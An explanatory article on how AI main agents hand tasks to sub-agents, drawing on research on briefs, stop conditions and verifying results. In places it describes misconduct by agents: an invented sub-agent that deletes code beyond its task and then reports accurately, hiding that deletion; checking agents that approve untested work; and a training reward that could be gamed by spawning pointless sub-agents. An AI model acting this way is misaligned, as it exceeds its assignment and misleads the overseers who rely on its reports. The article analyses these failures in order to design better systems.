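# Bounding tasks given to AI sub-agents: unstated assumptions, missing stop conditions and unchecked results

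## How a task is handed to a sub-agent, and three ways it goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools. It searches files or runs a program, reads the result, picks the next step, and repeats this until it stops. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. On a large job, one agent can hand part of the work to another. The agent that holds the whole job is the main agent (some systems call it the lead agent or the orchestrator), and the agent it starts for a single task is a sub-agent. This design is now common. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents and found that nine support sub-agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

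A sub-agent works out of the main agent's sight and sends back a short report. This can go wrong in three ways. The sub-agent may work from an unstated assumption, it may have no rule for when to stop, and the main agent may accept its report without checking it. To fix these problems, some people who build these systems want better-written instructions, others want less delegation, and others want software that enforces limits whatever the models do.

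### Context and harness

A model gets almost all its information about a task from its context, a single long text containing the instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier steps and the output of the tools it has used. As the context fills up, models recall its contents less accurately, even before it reaches its maximum length. Engineers call this effect context rot. Anthropic reports that it appears in all models, though accuracy declines more gently in some.

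The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, does everything else. When the model outputs a request to run a test, the harness runs the test and puts the output into the context. Barbaste and colleagues write this as agent = model + harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness's jobs include deciding what the model sees, which tools it may call and when execution may stop.

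A rule for a sub-agent can be written into its instructions or built into the harness. The model can misread or lose track of an instruction such as "don't edit any files". If the harness never gives the sub-agent an editing tool, the rule doesn't depend on the model reading and remembering an instruction.

### Why systems delegate

An agent hands a task to a sub-agent mostly to save context. Suppose it needs one fact from somewhere in forty files. If it reads all forty itself, their contents sit in its context alongside the requirements and decisions it needs for the rest of the job. OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the Codex documentation, calls it "context pollution" when useful information gets buried this way. A sub-agent can read the files in its own context and return a paragraph. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read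 and write) and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

Sub-agents can also run in parallel, so several independent tasks take only as long as the slowest one. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* gives two more reasons to use them. A sub-agent can carry specialised instructions, such as for database migrations, that would be noise to the main agent. The harness can also restrict a sub-agent's tools, so one that reviews documents can read them but can't change them.

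Delegation doesn't make the job cheaper overall, because each sub-agent makes its own model calls. OpenAI notes that such workflows use more tokens than a comparable run by a single agent. Delegation does save room in the main agent's context by keeping the details of the work out of it, but this also means the main agent can't see those details.

### One delegation, step by step

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, a system for long research tasks on the web, write the cycle down exactly. The main agent has a history *H*, which contains the user's question and every thought, tool call and result so far. At some step it calls a tool named `call_sub_agent` and passes it a text *b*, the brief. The harness opens a new context, puts *b* into it and starts a model there. In SearchSwarm this is the same model again, so "sub-agent" here means a separate context and nothing more exotic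 than that. The sub-agent thinks, calls tools and reads results for as many steps as it takes, and then writes a report *r*. The complete record of its work is

*H*_sub = (*b*, step 0, step 1, …, step *S*, *r*)

and the main agent receives only the last item. The report enters *H* as the result of a tool call, in the same place where a search result or the output of a test would go.

The sub-agent therefore can't see *H*. It doesn't know what the user originally asked for, what the main agent has already ruled out, or why anybody wants the answer, unless the main agent put that into *b*. The main agent can't see steps 0 to *S*, so it relies on *r* to learn which searches the sub-agent ran, which of them failed and what the sub-agent skipped.

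Commercial systems give a sub-agent a little more than the brief. In Claude Code, it normally also gets its own system prompt, its tool definitions, the project's standing instructions (a file called CLAUDE.md) and a snapshot of the state of the code. But the brief is the only thing the main agent itself passes on, so Anthropic advises putting any necessary file paths, error messages and decisions directly into it. Claude Code also saves a record of the sub-agent's steps to disk, where a person can read it, but by default that record never enters the main agent's context.

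Some systems can instead start the sub-agent with a full copy of the context. Claude Code calls this a fork, and the sub-agent inherits the entire conversation so far. In current versions, the main agent can start a fork on its own. Anthropic recommends forks for tasks where any other sub-agent would need too much background to be useful. A curated handoff falls between the fresh start and the full copy, giving the sub-agent a selected part of what the main agent has seen. Codex has a crude version. According to Barbaste and colleagues, it can pass on either the full history or only the last *N* turns, and it filters out intermediate tool calls and reasoning, so a Codex sub-agent can inherit the main agent's conclusions without the evidence behind them.

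A fork starts with a full copy of the main agent's context but returns only its final result. The main agent therefore has as little information about the fork's steps as it would about those of a sub-agent that started fresh.

### Three faults in one small task

In this invented example, a company is replacing the software library it uses to take payments. The main agent has moved the website's checkout to the new library. Before retiring the old one, it starts a sub-agent with this brief: "Check whether anything still uses the old one."

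The company's mobile app still uses the old library, but its code is in another repository (the store that holds one project's code). The user mentioned this to the main agent at the start of the job, but the main agent left it out of the brief. The sub-agent searches the repository in which the harness started it, finds no trace of the old library, and reports that nothing uses it. The main agent retires the library, and the next attempt to build the mobile app fails.

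The first problem was an unstated assumption. The main agent meant "anything" to cover all of the company's code, but the sub-agent took it to mean only the repository it was working in. "Uses" was also ambiguous, because it could include or exclude a line in a configuration file or a script that runs once a year. The sub-agent had to decide what both words covered, and it did so without telling anyone. Its report was true, but only of the place where it had looked.

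*Lost in Delegation* (2026) documents a case of a brief built on a wrong assumption. A user asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, the main agent, wrote a brief asking for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The sub-agent answered 2015, which is correct for the song. Its search results had included evidence for the right book three times, but its brief was about a song. The paper argues that a single agent suffers less from this kind of slip because its earlier assumptions and search results are still in its context when it reads the next result.

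The payments brief also lacks a stop condition, meaning a stated test or limit that ends a task, whether the task has succeeded, failed or run out of budget. One search that finds nothing would satisfy this brief. So would a week spent reading build logs. The sub-agent in the example stopped too early, but the same brief could just as well produce the opposite. Lan and colleagues describe what happens in web research when a brief contains only a bare instruction: sub-agents tend to search aimlessly or to re-investigate facts that the main agent has already confirmed. (They offer this as the reason for requiring fuller briefs, and put no number on it.)

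Overreach here means doing more than the main agent assigned, by answering a wider question, using more resources, or taking actions with effects outside the task. A sub-agent that reviewed the security of the whole payment system would be overreaching. So would one that launched many further sub-agents to help with the search, which can happen in Claude Code because it lets sub-agents start others up to three layers deep by default. The worst case is probably a sub-agent that finds a leftover use of the old library and deletes it. It could then report correctly that nothing uses the library, and the main agent would not know that this was true only because of the deletion.

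The main agent also went ahead without checking the report, although it could have asked the sub-agent what it had searched or repeated the search itself. A claim that something exists usually comes with a pointer the main agent can check, such as a file and line number. The only evidence that nothing exists is the extent of the search, which the sub-agent left out. The main agent therefore couldn't tell whether "Nothing uses it" came from a search of every repository, a search of one, or a search command that failed and returned an empty list.

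Any one of several changes would probably have saved the mobile app: mentioning the other repository in the brief, telling the sub-agent to keep searching until it had covered all the company's code, or having it report where it had searched. The argument over remedies is hard to settle partly because the same accident can support quite different ones.

Claude Code includes a sub-agent, Explore, for this kind of errand. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* says that Explore searches code using read-only tools, at a level of thoroughness the main agent chooses: quick, medium or very thorough. Because Explore has no tools for editing files, it is much less likely to delete a leftover use. The thoroughness level works as a rough stop condition, although "very thorough" still doesn't define what the search has to cover. The assumption could easily survive, however, because Explore skips the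 project's CLAUDE.md file to stay fast and cheap. If the company had recorded the location of the mobile app's code in that file, Explore would not have the note at the start unless the main agent repeated it in the brief.

### The first systematic count

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues made the first systematic count of failures in multi-agent systems. They began with 150 traces (complete records of a run) from five open-source frameworks working on programming and mathematics. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours reading them and building categories from what they found, without a list of expected failures. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes.

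To test whether other people could apply the definitions consistently, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces in three rounds of five, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which is high on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, they had just spent about ten hours resolving their differences. Human annotators reached 0.79 on two frameworks and two benchmarks that were not used to develop the taxonomy.

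For the full dataset of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model as the annotator. Given worked examples, it agreed with the human experts at a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that they had marked, and about 83% of the failures it marked were right. Five of the 14 modes correspond fairly closely to the faults in the payments example:

| Failure mode in MAST | Share of all recorded failures | Corresponding fault |
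| --- | --- | --- |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Unstated assumption |
| Not knowing the termination conditions | 12.4% | No stop condition |
| Repeating steps already completed | 15.7% | No stop condition |
| Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Unchecked result |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | Unchecked result |

The shares of all 14 modes add up to 100%, so 12.4% means about one in eight recorded failures, not one in eight runs. Together the five modes make up 52.2% of recorded failures. The right-hand column matches the modes only loosely, because Cemri and colleagues group them differently, under system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. The table could also include premature termination (6.2%), which is how the sub-agent in the payments example failed.

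The figure for clarification probably understates the problem of unstated assumptions. A sub-agent asks only if it detects that something is missing, and an annotator can hardly mark a failure to ask when the agent had no visible reason to. In one trace, an agent that handled a phone service had the required username format but didn't tell the supervising agent. The supervisor didn't ask for it, and the logins failed repeatedly.

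The annotators found that many checking agents did only superficial checks, even when told to be thorough. For example, ChatDev, a framework that simulates a software company, produced a chess program that passed review because the code compiled, though nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the high-level goal of the task, ChatDev's success on their programming problems rose by 15.6% with the same model.

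These findings apply only partly to a main agent with sub-agents, because most of the traces come from frameworks in which agents play roles in a simulated company or discuss mathematics problems. Only 255 of the 1,642 traces come from HyperAgent, AppWorld and Magentic-One, which have a clear central agent handing out work. Still, in the small samples that Cemri and colleagues compared, two of these three showed the same faults. AppWorld often stopped too early, possibly because nothing in its design marked the end of a task, and HyperAgent's main problems were repeated steps and incorrect verification.

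The models are also old. Most runs used GPT-4o or other models of the GPT-4 generation, some used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the rest used two open models of similar or earlier date. The frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, and one of the task sets consisted of programs such as Tic-Tac-Toe and Sudoku. The counts are out of date as rates, and newer measurements of wrong reports have replaced them, but the failures they cover are still a useful list of what to look for.

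MAST is incomplete even as a list. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares it with a larger taxonomy drawn from published studies and problems developers recorded on GitHub. Of 50 randomly chosen failures, 39 did not fit any MAST mode. MAST does make finer distinctions than the larger one about coordination between agents, which is the part that matters most for delegation.

A mode's share of failures is also a poor guide to how much damage it does. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST modes to newer models working as single agents to diagnose faults in computer clusters. For all three models tested, incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Some of that gap follows from the definition, because an agent that checks a wrong diagnosis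 and approves it has verified incorrectly. Step repetition, the most common mode in both studies, appeared in 71% of Gemini's failed runs and 59% of its successful ones.

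## The case for writing better instructions

In the payments example, one more sentence in the brief would have saved the mobile app. People who favour better instructions think most delegation failures are like this. When a sub-agent searches the wrong place or doesn't know when to stop, the brief is the first thing to suspect. It is also easy to fix, since adding a hundred words takes very little effort compared with the work that follows and doesn't require rebuilding the harness. Language models also write well, so developers can probably prompt or train them to write clear assignments.

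### Anthropic's Research system

Much of the early support for this view came from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). The system, called Research, lets Claude answer questions by searching the web and the user's documents. Its lead agent starts several sub-agents at once and can start more after reading their reports.

In early versions, the agents started 50 sub-agents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and distracted each other with constant updates. When the engineers ran the system's real prompts and tools in simulations and watched the agents step by step, they also saw agents keep searching after finding enough. They addressed these problems mainly by changing the prompts.

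Anthropic's engineers at first let the lead agent write short briefs, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The brief was vague enough to allow all of this. Anthropic concluded that every brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

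The agents also misjudged how much effort a question needed, so the engineers added numerical guidelines to the lead agent's prompt. Simple fact-finding gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might get two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might get more than ten sub-agents with clearly divided responsibilities. These guidelines work as a rough stop condition, but a lead agent can still exceed them because they are only text in a prompt.

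Needless sub-agents waste tokens. In Anthropic's data, agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent. Multi-agent systems therefore made sense only for fairly valuable tasks.

In a 2025 internal test at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. Newer models have since replaced both, and the figure didn't isolate the value of good briefs, because the multi-agent system could also use far more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance.

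The account gives no before-and-after score for the fuller briefs. It does say that early in development a prompt change might raise success from 30% to 80%, an effect large enough to spot with a handful of test queries. It also warns that small changes to the lead agent can alter the sub-agents' behaviour unpredictably. Overall, the account is good evidence that vague briefs cause trouble, but weaker evidence of how much of it better briefs would prevent.

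### What a good brief contains

SearchSwarm, the web research system described earlier, has a longer list of requirements. Lan and colleagues instruct the main agent to treat each sub-agent as a collaborator new to the investigation. Besides the task itself, the brief must explain why the task matters to the larger question, what the main agent has established, what remains uncertain, and which leads it has tried or ruled out. It must also clearly separate hypotheses, confirmed facts and open gaps. That last requirement bears most directly on unstated assumptions, because a sub-agent told that something is a guess has a reason to question it.

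The main agent never delegates decisions about which hypothesis to pursue, when to end the investigation or which of two conflicting reports to believe, because only it can see the findings from every subtask. Sub-agents gather evidence and test specific leads. They must cite a source for every important conclusion so that the main agent can tell a well-supported claim from an invented one.

Neither Anthropic's four parts nor SearchSwarm's list includes an explicit stop condition for the sub-agent. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that every brief state when to stop and report uncertainty, along with the exact question, the permitted sources and actions, the success criteria, and the format of the report. It also advises never delegating "fix everything".

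Put together, these recommendations would turn the payments brief into something like this:

| Part of the brief | For the payments task |
| --- | --- |
| Exact question | Find every remaining use of the old library in code, configuration files and scripts |
| Why it matters | The company is about to retire the library, and anything still using it will break |
| What is known and unknown | The website's checkout has already moved; nobody has checked the mobile app |
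| Sources and permitted actions | Search the website's repository and the mobile app's; don't change any files |
| Stop condition | Stop after searching both repositories completely, or after 30 tool calls |
| What to return | Each use with its file and line, the places searched, any search that failed, and any assumptions made |

A developer can build some of the requirements for good instructions into the delegation tool. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a system that creates sub-agents as it needs them, the main agent delegates by filling in separate fields for the instruction, the context, the model and the tools. Only the instruction and the model are compulsory, so the main agent can leave the context blank. Making the context compulsory would prevent this, though what the main agent entered could still be wrong.

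Prompting for a full brief doesn't guarantee one either. Lan and colleagues print a sample brief from a question about an Australian motorway. Three sub-agents had already returned the same answer, the Coomera Connector in Queensland. The question seemed to require that the consortium building the motorway had also built the first section of a national railway. The main agent then found that these were two different consortia, with only one company, Fulton Hogan, in both. It sent out two more sub-agents to check the weak points.

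The brief for one sub-agent is clear and specific. It asks whether Fulton Hogan led both consortia and who its partners were, and it suggests five searches. But it leaves out the user's question, the reason the answer matters and any stop condition. Lan and colleagues chose this run to illustrate their design principles, yet the main agent followed only some of its instructions. The harness limits each sub-agent to 50 turns, and on BrowseComp a noticeable share of sub-agents reach that limit.

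### Whether better instructions raise accuracy

Lan and colleagues also tested how much the instructions help. They gave DeepSeek V3.2, a large open model, 200 BrowseComp questions in three set-ups.

| Set-up | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Base research framework, with no delegation | 47.7 |
| The same framework plus a delegation tool, with only its parameters described | 50.0 |
| Full SearchSwarm harness | 57.7 |

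Adding the bare tool raised the score by 2.3 points, or fewer than five questions, which could easily be chance. The full harness added another 7.7 points. Being able to delegate seems to have helped little until the model also had instructions for doing it, as supporters of better instructions would expect.

It's much less clear that the briefs made the difference, because the experiment switched on several changes together. The full harness encourages delegation, requires fuller briefs and makes sub-agents cite their sources. Its prompts also contain general research advice, such as comparing rival answers side by side. DeepSeek V3.2 called sub-agents much more often under the full harness, so some of the gain may come from delegating more. Citations may also have contributed by helping the main agent catch bad reports. Running the full harness with one-line briefs, and then again without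 the citation rule, would help separate these explanations.

Tongyi DeepResearch, a much smaller model built for web research, never called a sub-agent when given the same harness and prompts. The researchers conclude that delegation requires explicit training. That seems too strong, since DeepSeek V3.2 delegated after prompting alone, but it probably holds for some models.

### Training a model to delegate

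Lan and colleagues therefore trained Tongyi DeepResearch on examples. They recorded other runs of the harness and kept those that ended in a correct answer, except any with faults such as repeated identical tool calls or invented citations. In some runs they paired a strong main agent with a weaker sub-agent, reasoning that unreliable reports would force the main agent to divide the work more deliberately and check the results more rigorously.

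The trained model scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, up from 43.4, but roughly a third of that improvement is probably unrelated to delegation. With the delegation tool switched off, the trained model still scored 52.0 on the 200-question subset, against 43.5 for the original, so the training seems to have made it a better researcher in general. Selecting runs by their final answers is also a loose test of a brief, because a brief that rests on an unstated assumption passes whenever the assumption is true.

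Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, describes training only the main agent this way. The sub-agents are frozen, meaning that they run on earlier versions of the model that the training doesn't change.

The sub-agents are frozen because a run's outcome is a poor guide to which agents did well. A sub-agent can do its part perfectly in a run that fails, or badly in one that succeeds. If the main agent and the sub-agents were learning at the same time, it would be hard to tell whether to correct the assignment or the work. With frozen sub-agents, the main agent treats a report as an observation, like a page of search results. It has to get better results from the sub-agents it has, so it must learn what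 to delegate, when, and how to split the work.

The reward for a run has three parts:

*r* = λ₁ · *r*_parallel + λ₂ · *r*_finish + *r*_perf

The first term, *r*_parallel, rewards the main agent for starting sub-agents. Moonshot added it because the main agent otherwise tended to settle into doing everything itself, a failure the company calls serial collapse. But this reward can also teach a model to start dozens of sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the work. The middle term, *r*_finish, counters this by rewarding the share of sub-agents that complete their tasks. The last term, *r*_perf, measures how well the whole job turned out. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only *r*_perf counts.

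A trivial task is easy to finish, so *r*_finish can't prevent pointless spawning alone. Moonshot also limits each run by its critical steps, a measure of how long the run takes when sub-agents work in parallel:

critical steps = Σ over stages *t* of (*S*_main(*t*) + max over *i* of *S*_sub,*i*(*t*))

Here *S*_main(*t*) is the number of steps the main agent takes in stage *t*, and *S*_sub,*i*(*t*) is the number taken by sub-agent *i*. Each stage's total is the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose the main agent takes one step to start three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The total is 31. Splitting the longest task into two parallel halves of 15 steps would reduce it to 16, while adding five more sub-agents with short tasks would leave it at 31. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, explains that more subtasks help only if they shorten this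 critical path. The five extra sub-agents would use tokens, but the measure doesn't penalise the main agent for starting them or give it a reason to.

With sub-agents, Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4 on BrowseComp, against 60.6 for the same model working alone. Much of that gap comes from the single agent running out of context. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its history, it scored 74.9, leaving 3.5 points attributable to delegation. The gain in speed is larger. On WideSearch, which tests collecting many facts at once, the version with sub-agents reached the same accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster. These results show that training can teach a model to divide work usefully. They provide little direct evidence about the briefs, because a main agent can improve its score by choosing better tasks to delegate without describing them any better.

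### How well models assign tasks

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked at the assignments themselves. It tested ten models as main agents on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. The main agent couldn't use tools or answer on its own, and the harness hid part of the material from it, so it had to work through sub-agents. For each assignment, it picked one of six mostly smaller models to run the sub-agent.

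Another language model then read the records and graded each main agent from 0 to 100 on how it split up the job, how it delegated and how it combined the results. For a high delegation grade, the main agent had to assign tasks that were "concrete, bounded, and actionable". The grading instructions list common faults, including vague roles such as "check this", tasks too broad for one helper, sub-agents with overlapping jobs, and sub-agents that never receive a clear task. The delegation grades had a correlation of 0.77 with a human annotator's, which is probably high enough for comparing models but not for relying on any single grade.

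By these grades, models are better at handing out work than at using what comes back. Combining results was consistently the weakest of the three skills, and the weaker models did especially badly at it. GPT-5.4 had the highest and steadiest grades. (All ten models are older than the strongest ones available now, so the ranking matters less than the pattern.)

Delegation was harder on tasks that need several kinds of helper. One of these is Treasure Hunt, a game in which the main agent sends scouts and carriers across a hidden map to open chests and bring them back to base. GPT-5.4 did best, but its sub-agents delivered only about 10% of the treasure by value. Poor assignments don't fully explain this, because the sub-agents ran on fairly weak models.

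Gao and colleagues also tested whether written advice improves a main agent. They used models to turn records of earlier runs into three kinds of notes: workflows for a type of task, short practical tips, and profiles of what each sub-agent model does well and badly. Adding the notes to GPT-5.4's context raised its scores on four tasks by about 4 points on average. The gain was 0.25 points on understanding long sets of documents and about 6.5 on writing long texts. Removing the profiles lowered scores the most, by 2.5 points on average, so a main agent apparently benefits from knowing the strengths and weaknesses of the sub-agents it briefs.

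The notes also helped other models, improving 14 of 16 results across four different main agents. Because the notes came from runs on SwarmBench, the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar work. Good instructions for delegating seem to depend a lot on the task, and notes from the wrong kind of task could lower performance. On a broad web search task, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.05 without notes and 23.60 with notes from the same task, but only 11.42 with notes from the document-reading task.

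A clear task can also rest on a false premise. The grading instructions for delegation focus on clarity and fit. GPT-5's brief about *The Night We Met* was concrete, bounded and actionable, but it asked about a song when the user wanted a book.

### Assumptions the writer doesn't notice

The main objection to relying on better instructions is that a writer can't state an assumption it doesn't know it is making. In the payments example, the main agent could write something under every heading of the fuller brief and still leave out the mobile app if it had lost track of what the user said about it.

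*Lost in Delegation* measured how often main agents put false details into their briefs. The users' requests listed titles and asked for release years, and the researchers counted any description of the kind of work, such as "novel", as the main agent's addition. For books published before GPT-5's training data ended, these descriptions were right 93% of the time when the model had to delegate every item. For books from 2026, they were right 6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's descriptions of the 2026 books were never right, and every author that a main agent named for those books was wrong.

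*The Calamity Club* is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, but in one case GPT-5 prompted its sub-agent for the year of a film with that title. The sub-agent guessed 1913, even though its search results included evidence of the novel, and GPT-5 gave that year as its answer.

Adding a description helped with familiar books but hurt with new ones, and the main agent apparently couldn't tell reliably which kind it had. A rule that demands fuller briefs could make this worse, because it pushes the main agent to supply detail whether or not it has any. Delegation isn't the only cause of wrong descriptions, since GPT-5 also added some to its searches for 2026 books when working alone, though 63% of its descriptions were right.

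People usually reply that instructions can ask a model to state its assumptions. GPT-5 named authors much less often for unfamiliar books, so it seems to have had some ability to detect gaps in its knowledge. SearchSwarm's rule about separating hypotheses from facts could draw on that ability. If the brief had explained that the user gave only a title, which might belong to a film, the sub-agent would have been free to report the novel.

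The sub-agent can list its assumptions too. In the payments example, it could have reported that it took "anything" to mean the repository it was working in. The user had told the main agent about the mobile app, so the main agent would have had a good chance of spotting the mistake. This works because the two agents have different information, so one may notice a mistaken assumption that seemed natural to the other.

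It works less well when the mistake is already in the brief. The main agent told the sub-agent looking for *The Calamity Club* that it was a film, so the sub-agent wasn't making an assumption of its own. It would have needed a different instruction, to report any evidence that the brief was wrong.

A second reader might catch some of these problems before the work starts. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends fresh sub-agents for reviewing code, because they don't inherit the assumptions and blind spots of the main conversation. A developer could also use one to review briefs. It might well flag "anything" as unclear, but it would have no information about the mobile app, so it could find an ambiguous word more easily than a missing fact.

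The other option is for the sub-agent to ask. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of specialised agents doing company work, found that when a request lacks information agents need to act, they sometimes ask for clarification and otherwise stall. But the payments sub-agent wasn't stuck, so it had no obvious reason to ask.

Evidence from agents working for people also supports writing better instructions. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks with missing details. When the missing details were constraints, such as which data an agent may use or which changes need approval, the agents seldom asked about them, and the estimated benefit of asking was limited. The paper recommends that whoever writes the brief state the constraints before delegating.

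Training may improve the questions that models ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measured which kinds of missing information most affect success on programming tasks, and used the results to train a model to ask more useful questions. Those questions are for a user, who normally knows what they want. A main agent's answers are less dependable, because it may still hold a false assumption it put into the brief.

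Sub-agents also need some support from the harness to ask questions. In SearchSwarm, they have tools for searching, reading pages and running code, but none for sending a question back. In the 2025 version of Research, the lead agent waited for each batch of sub-agents to finish and couldn't steer them while they ran. Under either design, a sub-agent with a question would have to stop early and return the question as its report, and the main agent would have to start another sub-agent with a corrected brief. The main agent should probably tell sub-agents explicitly in the brief to return questions this way, since a sub-agent expected to deliver findings may guess instead.

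*Lost in Delegation* comes closest to testing whether it helps to simply tell sub-agents to mention problems. In one experiment it instructed them to report failed retrieval attempts, and in another it prohibited repeated searches with the same meaning. Both changes brought only limited gains. Neither instruction asked the agents to list their assumptions, so the case for doing that, the most promising approach, still rests mostly on argument.

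## The case for keeping the work in one agent

A brief can contain only what the main agent knew when writing it. The sub-agent then makes decisions as it works, and other sub-agents working at the same time can't see them. Some engineers therefore think that splitting the work is the problem, and that the main agent should do most side tasks itself.

### Cognition's argument

The best-known version of this view comes from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, describes a main agent building a copy of Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The main agent assigns the background to one sub-agent and the bird to another. The first misreads its task and draws scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. The main agent then has to combine two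 pieces that don't fit together.

Yan thinks it isn't enough to send each sub-agent the user's original request, because a real request is usually a conversation, and the main agent has often run several tools before deciding how to divide the job. Any detail from the conversation or the tool calls could change what a subtask means. So Yan wants agents to share full traces, which is close to the full-copy start described earlier.

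Even with full copies, the bird and the background could still clash in style, because neither sub-agent can see what the other is drawing. Yan writes that "actions carry implicit decisions". Drawing the first pipe settles much of how the game looks, though nobody wrote that down as a decision. An agent writing code also makes an implicit decision when it chooses what a function returns if it finds nothing. A better brief could have fixed the payments example, but no brief can pass on a decision that nobody has made yet. The main agent could make some of these decisions in advance if it foresaw them.

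Yan would by default rule out any design that breaks these principles. The simplest design that follows them is a single agent that does everything in order. For jobs too long for one context, Yan suggests using a separate model to compress the history into key details, events and decisions, but warns that this is hard to get right. A compressed history can also lose information, just as a brief can. But only one agent acts on it at a time, so no parallel worker can make conflicting decisions.

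Yan did approve of sub-agents that only answer questions. In mid-2025, Claude Code's sub-agents usually wrote no code and never ran alongside the main agent. They saved space in the main agent's context, and a well-defined question needs little background. The payments search looks like this kind of question, so Yan's rule would probably have allowed it. A main agent that did the search itself would at least have had the user's remark about the mobile app in its context.

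### Parallel agents working on the same code

Yan's essay contains no measurements. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested the claim about conflicting decisions on 155 pairs of programming requests. In one example, one request is to sort a list without regard to capital letters, and the other is to add an option to sort it in descending order. One piece of code can do both, but two agents that each see only one request may rewrite the same line in ways that work separately and conflict when combined.

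They call pairs like this contradictory. In complementary pairs, the two pieces of code have to use the same conventions for exchanging data. With both requests in one context, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62% of the contradictory pairs and 86% of the complementary ones. When two copies worked in parallel, each unaware of the other, they solved 16% and 57%.

Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss while using more tokens. The agents mostly wrote about the right things, but they read messages late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

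These results support Yan's argument about hidden decisions, but they exaggerate the danger for ordinary delegation. Mediratta and colleagues kept only pairs of contradictory requests for which simply combining two correct solutions fails. The requests also came from separate people, whereas a main agent has both requests in its context and could notice the conflict before writing any briefs.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) covers a similar failure, in which two patches merge without a textual conflict but break when they run together. On tasks built around 12 helper functions in Django, a web framework, the patches interfered 97% of the time. An ideal message about the other agent's change repaired 82% of the failures. So the missing information helps when agents receive it, and the difficulty is getting them to send and use it. The 97% rate doesn't measure how common the problem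 is in practice. Unresolved clashes seemed rare among real code changes that people had reviewed.

The results are more mixed for jobs that span several repositories. *WideSWE* (2026) compared one run of GPT-5.6-Sol over all the repositories with a separate run for each, using the same prompts on 89 tasks. The joint runs solved 36 tasks and the separate runs solved 32 (counts calculated from the reported percentages). The separate runs used 3.13 times as many model requests. They fixed more bugs (13 of 29, against 10) but completed fewer new features (19 of 60, against 26). This fits Yan's argument fairly well, since a new feature often needs matching decisions in several places, while a bug may be in just one.

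In the joint runs, however, the agent sometimes never edited a repository that needed changes. Separate runs succeeded on 60% of these neglected repositories, compared with 9% of the repositories that the joint runs had edited and got wrong. A single agent with a long job can apparently overlook part of it.

### Why a message can't beat the full context

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical argument for using one agent. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context, and *M* the messages that agents write from *C*. A standard theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

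*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much information one quantity carries about another. A message can't carry more information about the answer than the context it came from. It follows that the best possible guess from *C* is at least as accurate as the best possible guess from *M*. Anyone who has *C* could always write *M* first and then guess from that.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require several linked facts, giving each the same number of tokens for thinking. They used models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families. The single agent matched or beat the others at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which leaves almost no room to reason.

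The theorem assumes that the single agent uses its whole context perfectly. Real models don't, because of context rot, and Tran and Kiela accept that a multi-agent system can outperform a single agent that can't handle a long or noisy context. The argument also assumes that *M* is derived from *C* alone. A sub-agent that reads forty files reports on text the main agent has never seen, so its report can add information. The main agent could have read the files itself, but only by filling its own context.

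### MS-Eval

*MS-Eval*, published in October 2026, is the most direct test of when to delegate. Ding, Wang and colleagues used 166 office-type tasks, such as pulling course records into a spreadsheet, or reading five papers and preparing slides about them, and wrote an ideal delegation plan for each. They judged that 77 tasks needed no sub-agents and that the other 89 did, because parts of the work could run in parallel or would fill the main agent's context with material from exploratory searches.

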